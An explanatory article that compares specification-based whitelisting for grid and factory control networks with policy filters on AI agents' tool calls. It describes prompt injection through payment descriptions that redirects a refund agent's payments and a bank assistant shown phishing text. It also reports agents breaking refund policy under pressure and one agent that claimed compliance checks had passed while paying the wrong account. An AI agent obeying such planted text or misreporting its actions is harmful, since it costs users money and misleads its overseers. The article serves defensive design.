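# Whitelisting Permitted Actions and Operating Limits: From Industrial Intrusion Detection to AI Agents

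## Industrial control networks, AI agents and what a whitelist checks

A whitelist, or allowlist, is a list of what a system permits. Software compares each action with the list and blocks or reports anything not on it. Engineers use whitelists to protect the networks that control power grids, waterworks and factories, because the machines on them exchange a small, regular set of messages. Developers now use similar lists to check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software.

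In both industrial control networks and AI agents, a whitelist can miss a harmful act made up entirely of permitted steps. For example, a command may go to the right device, in the right format, with a value inside the limits, but at the wrong moment or from the wrong person. The main open question about whitelisting is how much of this misuse within the specification it can catch.

### A control room and a solar inverter

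NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines operational technology as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices that do. Industrial control systems are one example. When equipment is spread over a large area, as in a power grid, operators monitor and control it through the computers and networks of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system.

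Sen, van der Velde and colleagues (2022) describe the layout of an electricity grid's control network in *On Specification-based Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. A master station in the control room exchanges messages with remote terminal units, which are small computers at substations and plants. Each unit collects readings from nearby field devices, such as sensors, circuit breakers and inverters, and passes commands to them.

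A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Suppose one accepts power setpoints (targets for the power it should deliver) from 0 to 36 kW, about the size of the larger solar equipment in the laboratory grid that Sen and colleagues used. On a bright day with little demand, an operator wants to hold the inverter to 20 kW. The operator enters the figure, and the master station sends it in a message using IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC-104), a protocol that European grid operators often use for remote control. The message carries the value 20 and the address of the data point, here the inverter's setpoint. The remote terminal unit acknowledges the command and passes the value to the inverter, perhaps in a simpler protocol such as Modbus. According to Valdes and Cheung's *Intrusion Monitoring in Process Control Systems*, a Modbus request contains only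 a function code for the service wanted (such as reading a register or running a diagnostic) and sometimes a list of arguments.

Plain IEC-104 has neither encryption nor authentication, so an intruder who reaches the network can forge a command or alter a real one in transit. Many field devices are too old or too weak to run a secure replacement. Checking the traffic against a whitelist is attractive partly because it requires no change to the devices.

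### An agent that pays refunds

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Suppose a shop owner has such an agent for refunds, with two tools, `list_transactions` and `send_money`, and a cap of 100 euros per payment.

The owner types the prompt "Give Anna back the 40 euros she paid last week." A program sends the prompt to the model together with a description of each tool. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments, in this case `list_transactions` and a range of dates. Ordinary software, not the model, executes the call and adds the result to the text the model has received so far. The model uses this longer text to produce the next call, `send_money`, with Anna's account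 number and the amount 40. Once the confirmation comes back, the model writes a short reply to the owner and the loop ends.

Real test suites contain tasks much like this one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 tasks for agents to do in simulated applications, including an online bank. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) lists banking requests from that suite, including one to refund an account holder whatever they had sent.

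The result of `list_transactions` contains text written by strangers, because anyone who pays the shop can fill in the payment's description. The model receives this text in the same form as the owner's request, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. To redirect the agent, an attacker can hide instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection.

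### Signatures, learned models and written specifications

Most intrusion detection still relies on signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks, such as a specific sequence of bytes. Software that matches traffic against signatures seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses attacks that nobody has catalogued.

Other detectors learn what is normal by recording traffic for some weeks and fitting a model to it. They raise an alarm when later traffic departs from the model. This can expose a new attack, but it also produces false alarms when legitimate events were missing from the recording. For example, if no technician did maintenance in those weeks, the first maintenance visit sets off the detector. And if an intruder was already active during the recording, the intruder's traffic becomes part of what counts as normal.

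A specification is a written description of permitted behaviour, usually drawn from documents (the protocol standard, the network plan, the inverter's data sheet) rather than from recorded behaviour. Specification-based intrusion detection raises an alarm whenever observed behaviour departs from that description, so it needs no examples of attacks. Suppose the inverter's recorded setpoints all fell between 10 and 30 kW. A model learned from them may well flag 36 kW, even though the inverter can deliver it. A rule from the data sheet allows 36 kW and flags 37 kW. A signature flags either value only if the message matches a known attack.

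Nweke (2021), in *A Survey of Specification-based Intrusion Detection Techniques for Cyber-Physical Systems*, places specifications between signatures and learned models, with the low false-alarm rate of the former and the latter's ability to detect new attacks. This is a fair description if the specification is complete and correct. It is less certain that one can get such a specification, and Nweke lists both the labour of extracting it and the problem of checking that it is correct as unsolved.

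The methods differ more in their rules than in their software. Snort is normally loaded with signatures of attacks, but Valdes and Cheung used it to check traffic against a specification. They described the proper Modbus traffic, including the function codes that a device should accept, and then wrote Snort rules that matched everything else.

The idea dates from the 1990s, when it was applied to Unix programs that run with the system administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts them. A flaw in one of these privileged programs can give the user those powers. *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring*, by Ko, Fink and Levitt (1994) at the University of California, Davis, proposed comparing the system's log of what such a program did, called an audit trail, with a specification of the program's security-relevant behaviour. In *Specification-based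 Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, Ko (1995) explained that signature methods required someone to know the flaw in advance, and the flaws were subtle and hard to find. It was easier to write down what the program was for. The team's prototype detected several known attacks at once, although none of its specifications described an attack. A 1997 paper by Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Levitt extended the approach to security-critical programs in distributed systems. Nweke credits this paper with introducing specification-based detection.

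### What a rule can examine

The Davis specifications concerned files and system privileges. Rules for a power grid or a payment agent cover different subject matter, but they still specify four things that can be tested: who acts on what, the values sent, the order of the actions, and the resulting state.

| What the rule tests | Solar inverter | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on what | Only the control room's master station may send setpoints to this inverter's remote terminal unit | The agent may call `list_transactions` and `send_money` and no other tool |
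| Values | The setpoint lies between 0 and 36 kW | The amount is at most 100 euros |
| Order | A setpoint may follow only after both ends have opened the connection properly | A payment may follow only after `list_transactions` has returned a payment from the same account |
| Resulting state | The voltage on the local line would stay within its limits | No customer would have received more in refunds than they paid |

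The first two rows contain the basic rules for both examples. An engineer could add the order and state rules, but doing so has drawbacks.

The simplest rules specify who may act on what. On an industrial network, such a rule usually covers a flow, meaning the traffic between a given client and server over a given protocol and server port. It can also tie operations to roles, for example by allowing a sensor to send measurements but not commands. Rules about values set operating limits, the range within which a device or process may run. Both kinds can be stateless, which means the software can check each message or tool call without using any others.

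Rules about order are stateful. The verdict on an action depends on earlier actions and their results, so the software has to keep a record of them. Sekar and Uppuluri (1999), in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*, give the example of a pattern that matches when a program opens a file and closes it without reading or writing anything. The sequence is odd even though each step is harmless. The record can also hold facts for later comparison. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a rule for a retail agent requires that a refund go either to the original payment method or to a gift card. The software needs a record of how the customer paid to apply that rule.

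A consequence check goes further by predicting the state an action would lead to and permitting the action only if that state is acceptable. For the refund agent, this takes simple arithmetic on the payment history. For the inverter, it takes a model of the local grid and current grid readings, and the same command can be acceptable one minute and unacceptable the next.

### Detectors that report and filters that block

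An industrial detector usually stands beside the traffic. The appliance that Valdes and Cheung describe receives a copy of every packet from a port on the network switch, and it cannot open a connection of its own. If someone sends the inverter a setpoint of 50 kW, the message reaches the remote terminal unit at the same time as the copy reaches the detector. Software raises an alarm, and a person then has to act. (The inverter may refuse the value by itself, but that is the inverter's doing.)

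This arrangement makes sense because, as Valdes and Cheung note, operators of control systems care most about availability and integrity, which physical safety depends on. A false alarm from a passive detector wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a filter that wrongly stops a command to open a circuit breaker could damage equipment.

Sekar and Uppuluri had moved from reporting deviations to blocking them on ordinary computers. They argued that an attack can damage a computer only through system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Their software intercepted each call just before the operating system carried it out, compared its arguments and its place in the sequence with the specification, and made a deviating call fail with an error code. One rule allowed `fingerd`, a small program that answers queries about a computer's users,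 to read only a few named files. Any attempt to open another file, or to write to a file, failed. Matching the patterns slowed the system by only 1 to 2 percent.

An action filter for an AI agent occupies the same position. It is software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call before it runs. *LedgerAgent* (2026) contains a trace from a simulated shop in which a customer returns a tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the $989.70 to go to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The agent agrees to the request, but the filter stops the call and returns the reason to the model, which can then propose a refund that the policy permits. A blocked refund causes a short delay and perhaps some loss of goodwill, so designers of agents can block actions more readily than grid engineers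 can.

A whitelist that "catches" an attack may therefore have stopped it or only alerted someone to it. If the attack is an irreversible payment, an alert after it goes through recovers none of the money.

### Outsiders, valid access and misled agents

Misuse can come from an outsider, a person with valid access, or an agent that has made a mistake or that someone has redirected. The basic rules protect much better against some of these than others.

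These whitelists work well against an outsider. For example, an unknown computer might get onto the grid operator's network and send the inverter a setpoint of 50 kW. Neither its address nor its connection is on the list, and the value is above the limit of 36 kW. Any one of these violations is enough for a passive detector to raise an alarm or for an inline filter to block the command.

Suppose the intruder has a working login to the control room. Valdes and Cheung mention that attackers could get in through equipment vendors' remote access, using credentials they know, and that insiders could misuse the system. At noon on a sunny day, the intruder uses the operator's workstation to set the inverter to 0 kW. The basic rules permit the command because it comes from the right machine, is the right type, arrives in the proper order and has a value within the limits. The grid loses up to 36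 kW that it may have been counting on. An operator sends the same command before routine maintenance, so some researchers doubt that any detector could distinguish the two from the traffic alone.

A user with valid access can also push an AI agent to break policy. The retail rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* addresses a case where a real customer presses the agent to send a refund to a PayPal account that was not used to pay for the order. Models as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied, although their instructions stated the policy.

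When an agent is redirected, the person who gave it the task has done nothing wrong. Blue41's *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant* reports a demonstration against a real bank's assistant. Text in the description of a tiny incoming transfer made the assistant show its user a phishing message when the user asked about recent transactions. Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants, so it has an interest in the threat, but prompt injection would reach the refund agent by the same route. The injected text can also be a plausible false fact instead of an instruction. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), an agent makes two proper refunds, then proposes refunding the same order again in the same session because of a planted statement that an earlier refund never arrived.

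An agent can also go wrong with no visible attacker. A simulated customer-service agent in *HARP* (2026) had to move $3,875 from account A041 to A049. It noted that the transfer had passed all compliance checks and then sent the money to A102. The tool call was well formed, and the bank's software reported success.

Suppose a stranger pays the refund agent's shop one cent and writes in the payment description that Anna's refund must go to a new account, with 55 euros added for her trouble. The agent calls `send_money` with 95 euros and the stranger's account number. The filter lets the payment through because the tool is on the list and the amount is under 100 euros. If the text had asked for 500 euros, the cap would have blocked the payment.

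## The case for whitelists in industrial control

Engineers who favour whitelists for industrial networks think that normal behaviour there is easier to describe than attacks. The traffic is repetitive, and the operator has documents describing the equipment. Attack samples are scarce, which makes it hard to write signatures or train a detector on attacks.

In *Using Model-based Intrusion Detection for SCADA Networks*, Cheung, Dutertre and colleagues (2006) argued for whitelisting in Modbus TCP, the version of Modbus that runs over ordinary computer networks. They acknowledged the approach had not caught on in office networks, where it is hard to specify what software should do in enough detail to detect attacks. They expected this to be easier in control networks because their layout seldom changes, they run few applications, and Modbus is a simple protocol. They also found very little published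 information about attacks on Modbus TCP, but this lack matters less for a detector based on normal traffic.

Attack data has remained scarce. In *Multiattribute SCADA-Specific Intrusion Detection System for Power Networks*, Yang, McLaughlin and colleagues (2014) called the lack of an open test dataset a significant challenge and attributed it to the sensitivity of operators' data. Sen and colleagues gave the same reason in 2022 for building on the standards and what a grid operator already knows about its own network.

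Industrial control traffic can be extremely regular. Goldenberg and Wool (2013), in *Accurate modeling of Modbus/TCP for intrusion detection in SCADA systems*, recorded traffic from the system that monitors Tel Aviv University's power grid. Its devices are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment. For many hours, one PLC received the same three queries every 30 milliseconds and returned three matching responses.

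### Rules for Modbus messages

Cheung and colleagues' simplest rule concerns the function code of a Modbus request, a byte with 256 possible values. Devices use values 128 to 255 to report errors, and 0 is invalid, so requests can use 1 to 127. The standard divides these into public functions, manufacturers' own functions and codes reserved for older products. An engineer who knows nothing about the devices on a network would have to allow all 127 codes.

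Knowing the device makes the rule much tighter. One that Cheung and colleagues studied did not support some of the public functions and had two of its manufacturer's own. For every request R to this device, their rule was:

function code(R) ∈ {1–8, 15–16, 65–66}

This leaves 12 permitted codes. An alarm on any other code may reveal someone exploring the device or trying to use a hidden function.

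Other rules relate one field to another. Function code 1 reads the state of a device's coils, which are single-bit on/off values. The request always has the same form, with one byte to identify the unit, one for the function code, two for the starting address and two for the number of coils. Its length field must therefore contain 6, so the rule is "if the function code is 1, the length is 6". A third kind of rule compares a request with its response. Modbus registers hold two bytes each, so a request for ten registers should produce 20 bytes of data. A longer response might be an attempt to overflow the memory the receiving program has set aside.

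Snort worked well for rules about single messages but poorly for rules about pairs of messages. Cheung and colleagues therefore began to build a second detector in PVS, a language that engineers normally use to prove that a design is correct, but whose specifications can also run as programs. For each request r, the detector computes `valid_request(r)` and raises an alarm if the result is false. It then computes `valid_response(r, s)` for the response s. An engineer can adapt the model to another device by changing a few parameters, without translating the specification into Snort rules by hand.

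The team also wrote rules about which machines could communicate with each other. Sandia National Laboratories had built a test network that included a flow computer, an industrial device whose only role on the network was to answer Modbus requests. Three Snort rules raised an alarm if any machine tried to connect to a port on the flow computer other than the Modbus one, if the flow computer tried to open a connection, or if a machine not listed as a Modbus client exchanged traffic with its Modbus port. The second rule helps detect an intruder who has taken over the flow computer and is trying to attack other devices from it.

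Sandia staged an attack on this network. The attacker broke into a computer on the corporate network, moved to a database server in the buffer zone between the corporate and control networks, and then to a second database server inside the control network. The attacker explored and attacked the Modbus devices from that second server. The message rules flagged requests with unsupported function codes, and the communication rules flagged steps that broke the expected pattern. But Cheung and colleagues reported neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, which Yang and colleagues later criticised. The test is evidence that such rules respond to a realistic attack, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

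Faisal, Cardenas and Wool, in *Modeling Modbus TCP for Intrusion Detection*, argued that rules taken from the protocol standard would be far too loose, because an attacker can easily find attacks that obey the standard. Two channels might both use only function code 3, which reads registers, but read different addresses and quantities. The researchers therefore added rules for each channel that specify the exact starting address, the exact quantity and a maximum wait of five seconds for a response.

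They saw two practical advantages in whitelists over learned models. When the configuration changes, an engineer can take new rules from the design documents and use them on the first day, while a learned model needs new recordings first. The alerts are also clearer, since an operator can act on "This channel does not use function code 16" but may not be able to act on "unknown transition". In their study, though, the plant would not release its configuration files, so they had to infer the rules from the traffic.

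### Whitelists of flows

Another approach whitelists network flows without reading the messages, so it works even when the manufacturer keeps the protocol secret. In *Flow Whitelisting in SCADA Networks*, Barbosa, Pras and Sadre (2013) built whitelists of this kind with four properties in each entry. For a PLC that uses Modbus, an entry might contain the address of the SCADA server that queries it, the PLC's address, port 502 and TCP. The entry leaves out the port the SCADA server connects from, which normally changes with each connection.

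Ideally the administrator would write this list from knowledge of the network. Barbosa and colleagues found that complete information was rarely available, so they learned a first version from recorded traffic. Their software groups packets into connections and identifies the server in each. If the recording includes the start of the connection, the server is the machine that received the opening request. Otherwise the software looks for a port number below 1024, which usually belongs to a standard service, then for a machine that uses the same port in several connections. If it finds neither, it treats the destination of the first packet as the server. Every flow in the learning period goes on the whitelist. This assumes that all the recorded traffic is legitimate and that most legitimate flows occur during the recording.

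The method was tested on traffic from two water treatment plants and an electricity and gas utility, and the resulting lists were compared in size with lists from two ordinary computer networks. The final column gives the number of alarms after one day of learning.

| Network | Days recorded | Internal machines | Flows | Flows per machine | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water plant 1 | 13 | 51 | 81 | 1.6 | 30 |
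| Water plant 2, control servers | 10 | 22 | 542 | 24.6 | 478 |
| Water plant 2, field devices | 10 | 14 | 23 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Electricity and gas utility | 86 | 388 | 1,188 | 3.1 | 1,037 |
| Educational organisation | 7.5 | 93 | 26,759 | 287.7 | – |
| University campus | 15 | 22,685 | 141,744,206 | 6,248.4 | – |

The difference in size strongly supports the view that control networks are special. A person could review 81 flows in an afternoon, but nobody could review 141 million. Attacks on the ordinary networks probably don't fully explain the gap, since Barbosa and colleagues counted only flows with traffic in both directions, which removes most scans.

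The number of alarms is less encouraging. At the utility, 1,037 of the 1,188 flows first appeared after the first day. Each raised only one alarm, because the researchers then added it to the whitelist. That is about 12 alarms a day on average, although they came in bursts.

Many of the alarms had ordinary causes. Some services pick a new port number for each session, so each session looks like a new flow. These services probably caused 437 of the 478 alarms among the control servers at the second water plant. Without these services, that network would have had 4.7 flows per machine. At the utility, a backup server took over from the main one on day 15 in what operators called a routine test. Around days 55 and 61, staff moved many devices to new addresses. Technicians logging in to configure equipment caused another 269 alarms. An administrator could prepare the whitelist for most of these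 events, but would have to anticipate them.

A few alarms deserved attention. At the first water plant, there were several single-packet attempts to connect to an unusual port. At the second, an authentication server was connecting directly to PLCs in the field, which the administrator said was against the rules.

The recordings contained no known attacks, so Barbosa and colleagues could only reason about what the whitelist would catch. It would catch a network scan, which would create many unlisted flows. It would catch other attacks only if they came from a machine without permission to use the service or targeted a service not on the list. They acknowledged that an operator's machine could send an invalid parameter to a PLC over a permitted flow without causing an alarm, and that an attacker could forge a permitted address. They advised administrators to start by flagging unlisted traffic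 and to consider blocking it only once they trusted the list.

Udd, Asplund and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Bro for Intrusion Detection in a SCADA System*, tested learned whitelists against attacks. They recorded about a week of IEC-104 traffic in a Stockholm laboratory and used traffic from two of the laboratory's four remote terminal units. After 24 hours of learning, the whitelists detected port scans from an unknown and a known computer, as well as a man-in-the-middle attack in which the attacker forged address announcements to make two machines send their traffic through a third. The whitelists caused no false alarms in the remaining days.

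The whitelists missed a fourth attack, as the researchers had expected. In this attack, a forged packet with the right addresses arrives just before the real packet, and the receiver discards the real one as a duplicate. A separate timing detector also missed it, because the monitoring software had removed the duplicates before they reached the detector. In the same week, the timing detector raised about 385 false alarms.

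### Rules for the order of messages

A whitelist of flows permits a master station to send any message to a PLC at any time. An automaton can restrict the order of those messages. It consists of states and rules for moving between them, and the software raises an alarm when a message does not fit the rules for the current state.

The automata of Goldenberg and Wool follow the repeating pattern between the operators' software and one PLC. In the case of the three queries and three responses, the automaton has six states in a circle. Each message becomes a 33-bit symbol, which records whether it is a query or a response, its function code, the starting address and the number of items. There are four possible outcomes:

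- If the message is the next one in the pattern, the automaton moves on.
- If it repeats the previous message, the automaton stays where it is and the software counts a retransmission.
- If it belongs elsewhere in the pattern, the automaton jumps to that place and the software counts a miss.
- If it is not in the pattern at all, the automaton returns to the start and the software raises an alarm.

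The recording equipment sometimes loses packets, so the software counts a miss but does not raise an alarm. An attacker could therefore send a familiar command at the wrong point in the cycle without triggering an alarm. The symbol also omits the value that a command writes.

Goldenberg and Wool needed only about 100 messages to learn a pattern. Their program tries candidate lengths n of 2, 4, 6 and so on. For each candidate, it builds an automaton from the first n messages, runs it on more traffic, and calculates P, the share of messages that produce a normal transition. It accepts the candidate if P is greater than n/(n+1). When n is smaller than the pattern's true length k, the automaton recognises only n of every k messages, so P = n/k. A candidate that is too short can never pass, because k is then at least n+1. With a true length of 6, for example, a candidate of 4 gives P = 0.67, below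 the threshold of 0.8, while a candidate of 6 gives P = 1 and passes. The proof requires clean traffic and a pattern with no repeated messages.

In 111 hours of traffic, the automata for five of the seven PLCs raised no alarm. In an earlier recording, the alarms coincided with technicians repairing the system. A sixth PLC had two slower cycles on top of the fast one, because the system averaged some counters every 15 minutes and reset others every 24 hours. As a result, its automaton counted 176,000 unknown messages. Adding a second automaton for the slower traffic reduced the number to 1,982. The researchers did not want to interfere with a working power system, so they injected no attacks, and these results cover only false alarms.

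The university system may also have been unusually regular. When Faisal and colleagues applied the same algorithm to a large American water plant, it found a usable pattern for only 27 of 94 channels. They left the reason for later work, but Kleinmann and Wool describe one possible cause in *A Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Model for Multi-Threaded SCADA Systems*. The operators' software may run several cycles at once and mix their messages, so the combined traffic can be irregular even when each cycle repeats perfectly. A single automaton for the mixture becomes very large and tends to raise false alarms.

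*Accurate Automata-Based Detection of Cyber Threats in Smart Grid Communication* (Havlena, Matoušek and colleagues, 2022) models IEC-104 traffic with probabilistic automata. The method divides traffic into conversations, such as a command followed by its confirmation and completion, and learns how often each kind occurs. For detection, it builds another automaton from a short window of new traffic and measures how far it is from the learned one.

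The first version used a single automaton for all normal traffic and produced 2,521 false positives on the test data. Normal traffic varies with the time of day and the task, so even harmless windows differed from the average. The new version learns a separate automaton from each part of the recording and compares new traffic with the closest one. It produced 3 false positives.

The greater precision did not help detect false values. Havlena and colleagues' method checks the type of each message and the reason for sending it but ignores the measurement or setpoint inside, so it could detect an altered value only if the value provoked an unusual reply. It also missed a flood of messages in the normal proportions, because its automaton records relative frequencies, which do not change with the number of conversations.

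### From a map of the grid to a set of rules

Sen and colleagues combined rules about connections, message order and message content, and generated them from a description of the grid. The description is a graph of linked items covering the electrical equipment, the computer network and the control devices. For the solar inverter, it would show the maximum power, the remote terminal unit that controls it and the address of its setpoint.

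An engineer adds a configuration file that lists the device types and attributes that need rules. A rule generator reads the graph and the configuration, extracts the relevant attributes and writes the rules to a file for the detector. Sen and colleagues see this as a way to use the operator's existing knowledge without calling in security experts. The rules fall into three domains.

| Domain | What the rules cover | Example |
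|---|---|---|
| Communication | Addresses, permitted connections and the order of messages | The master station may open an IEC-104 connection to this terminal unit |
| Assets | Known data points, the device that each belongs to and what the device may do | This setpoint address belongs to this inverter |
| Operation | Technical limits and whether a device could carry out a command | A setpoint may not exceed the inverter's maximum power |

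Some rules depend on circumstances. For example, a communication rule can allow remote logins only during weekend maintenance. An operation rule can base an inverter's permitted power factor (how its current and voltage line up) on its nominal power.

The detector works on a copy of the traffic and ignores packets that use none of the protocols in the specification. For an IEC-104 packet, it checks the addresses, looks for the connection on the whitelist, and compares the packet's sequence numbers with its counters for both ends. If the packet carries a command or a measurement, the detector also checks the contents against the asset and operation rules. A mapper then translates the packet into a symbol for two automata, one for the master station and one for the remote terminal unit.

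These are Mealy automata, which produce an output every time they move from one state to another, in this case a verdict on the packet. They have no final state because monitoring has no natural end. They use 15 symbols: one for sending and one for receiving each of the seven packet types, plus an error symbol for anything the mapper does not recognise. The two automata share these symbols and the same states, but some of their transitions differ because the two ends have different roles.

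A normal exchange begins when the master station asks to start data transfer. Both automata then move to the "STARTED" state, in which messages with commands and measurements are valid. The master station requests the current readings, the terminal unit confirms the request and sends its measurements, and the master station acknowledges them. If a command arrived before data transfer had started, the output would be invalid and the detector would raise an alarm.

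Sen and colleagues based these automata on the IEC-104 standard, while Goldenberg and Wool learned theirs from traffic at one site. The standard-based automata don't raise a false alarm when an operator sends a rare command, as long as the exchange follows the standard. But they are also more permissive, since they accept an intruder's traffic if it follows the standard.

### One setpoint command, check by check

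An unknown computer might send a solar inverter a setpoint of 50 kW when the limit is 36 kW. Sen and colleagues published a log of a similar case, in which they posed as a master station using an IEC-104 client from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing.

The first packet, a request for the remote terminal unit to start data transfer, causes three alerts. The sender's IP address is not in the specification (`IP_MISMATCH`), one of the ports is unknown (`PORT_MISMATCH`), and the whitelist contains no connection between these two machines (`NO_SUCH_CONNECTION`).

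The setpoint command follows 51 seconds later and causes two more alerts, one because this endpoint has no permission to send such a command (`INVALID_OPERATION`) and the other because the value is outside the inverter's range (`INVALID_SETPOINT`). Each of the five alerts includes the time, a reason in words, a description of the packet and a threat level, which is high in every case. The log contains no alert from the automata, presumably because the detector creates automata only for connections in the specification.

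Now suppose the intruder takes over the real connection and sends a 50 kW command through it. The addresses, ports and connection are all on the whitelist. The sequence numbers also match if the intruder has kept track of them. The data point belongs to the inverter, and the master station is allowed to send commands to it. Only the last rule, the 36 kW limit, produces an alert.

If the intruder asks for 30 kW instead, the command also satisfies that rule. The mapper translates the packet into "message sent" for the master station's automaton and "message received" for the terminal unit's. Both automata are in the "STARTED" state, where these messages are valid, so the detector raises no alarm.

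### The results, including ten missed packets

Sen and colleagues ran four tests of the detector in their laboratory grid, which had real inverters, a battery, a substation and a control room.

| Traffic | Events | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 | 0 |
| An unknown station requests measurements | 115 | 115 |
| An attacker on the real channel injects packets with a data point that does not belong to the device | 10 | 10 |
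| An attacker on the real channel injects packets with correct addresses and false measurements | 10 | 0 |

In the last test, the attacker added a little noise to the measurements but kept them within the technical limits. All ten injected packets satisfied every rule, so the detector missed them. These packets carried readings rather than commands, but the detector also has no check that would catch a false setpoint within the limits.

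The perfect scores in the other tests come from very little data. All 115 packets in the second test belonged to one exchange with one unknown station, so they are close to a single test repeated 115 times. The ten wrongly addressed packets also all broke the same rule. Fixed rules will catch this kind of violation every time if the software works, so the result is believable but not very informative.

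Avoiding false alarms also required tuning. One rule limits the round-trip time, the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Because delays vary in normal operation, a tight limit caused false alarms. These stopped when the researchers raised the limit to between 150 and 200 milliseconds. They suggest basing the limit on the variation measured on each network.

Two hundred events are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the events were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no alarm. At that rate, the roughly 9 million packets the Stockholm laboratory produced in a week would trigger about 136,000 false alarms. The true rate is probably much lower, because a rule produces the same result each time the same message repeats. Measuring it would require weeks of traffic from a working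 grid, including maintenance visits and equipment changes.

Sen and colleagues' detector missed half of the 20 packets of false data injected into intercepted IEC-104 channels, so their conclusion that it can reliably detect attackers who do this is too broad. The detector is reliable when the attacker uses the wrong data point or exceeds a limit.

Yang and colleagues' evaluation had a similar problem. Their detector caught all 50 abnormal packets among 500 and raised no false alarms. But each abnormal packet violated at least one of the detector's rules, so the test contained no misuse within the specification. They still wrote that the detector would catch all malicious packets in any given experiment.

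One of their rules could expose some false measurements. When a circuit breaker is open, the current through it should be close to zero. If a message reports an open breaker and a large current, at least one of the readings is wrong, even if each is within its own limits. An attacker would have to falsify both readings consistently to pass this check. The check would be less useful against the noise that Sen and colleagues added, because small errors may be consistent with the other readings.

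Although the detector missed ten packets, Sen and colleagues argue that the damage from such attacks may remain manageable, because an attacker who stays within the specification has to know the permitted addresses, data points and limits and comply with all of them. Causing more damage would take more actions, each of which could reveal the attacker. The attacker must also have explored the network and moved through it first, which may have left traces. Sen and colleagues propose sending the detector's alerts to a central system that combines them with other evidence and reconstructs the attack. Similarly, Havlena and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade their automata only by following the exact steps of normal communication.

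The argument about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because plain IEC-104 is unencrypted. An attacker who can intercept the channel can read the addresses and data points in use and see typical values. In the test that the detector failed, the attacker used data points from the normal conversation. Learning the technical limits may take more research, but an attacker who changes the observed values only slightly doesn't need to know them.

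A whitelist reduces the damage an attacker can do, but how much depends on the limits it sets. Sen and colleagues did not measure how much harm an attacker could do to their grid while staying within the rules.

The argument about traces has some experimental support. In the Sandia test, the attacker crossed several parts of the network before reaching the Modbus devices, and some of those steps broke the communication rules. In Stockholm, the whitelists detected the forged address announcements that put the attacker between two machines, so they could have exposed the intruder before any altered reading arrived. But an employee who already works at the operator's console does not need to take these steps.

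## The case for fixed rules on an agent's tool calls

Engineers who build action filters for AI agents expect that someone will eventually persuade the model to misbehave. Even if an owner puts every limit in the agent's instructions, a sentence in a payment description may override them. Ordinary code can't be persuaded this way, so in these engineers' view, software outside the model should check each tool call and refuse any that no rule permits.

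AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the natural place to check a model's calls is the program that executes them. AWS sees drawbacks in the alternatives. Fixed workflows give up the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and people who must approve every step get tired and stop reading what they approve. Checks inside each tool are more reliable than instructions in a prompt, but they are hard to audit once there are many tools.

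Microsoft tested an agent whose safety rules were only in its prompt, and more than a quarter of 45 adversarial prompts led to a violation. Both companies offer filters, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. An attacker can keep trying until a prompt works, so any failure rate is a problem when the action is a payment.

### From industrial rules to agent rules

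AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a sample rule in Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The rule permits a refund only if the user is John, the tool is `process_refund`, the call goes through a particular gateway and the amount is under $500. Each condition has a counterpart in an industrial whitelist.

| Industrial rule | Agent rule | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Flow: which client may contact which server | Which user's agent may call a tool, and which account, address or channel the call may reach | The destination is often an argument that the model writes |
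| Function code: which operations a device accepts | Which tools, or which operations of a tool, the agent may use | The developer chooses the tools and can offer very few |
| Operating limit: the range of a setpoint | The range of an argument, such as a refund under $500 | A data sheet gives the inverter's limit, but someone has to decide on the refund limit |

Two of the more detailed industrial rules also carry over to agents. Sen and colleagues tied each setpoint address to one device. Similarly, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent in a simulated shop act only on orders that belong to the customer it is serving. The agent must also read an order's status before changing the order, much as an IEC-104 command is valid only after data transfer has started.

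### NOMOS: turning a written policy into rules

Somebody has to write these rules, but many companies already have a policy in ordinary language. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a policy into a filter.

The compiler first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, but it can only name the tools a rule applies to and complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, which a person prepares beforehand. For the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model picks the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The compiler runs this step five times and keeps the proposals that appear in a majority of the runs.

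The result is one of two kinds of rule. A forbidden-action rule blocks a call while its condition holds, as in the airline example. A precondition rule blocks a call until its condition holds, for example until the customer has confirmed a booking. If a fact is missing, such as a record of that confirmation, a precondition rule blocks the call but a forbidden-action rule lets it through, so the compiler prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

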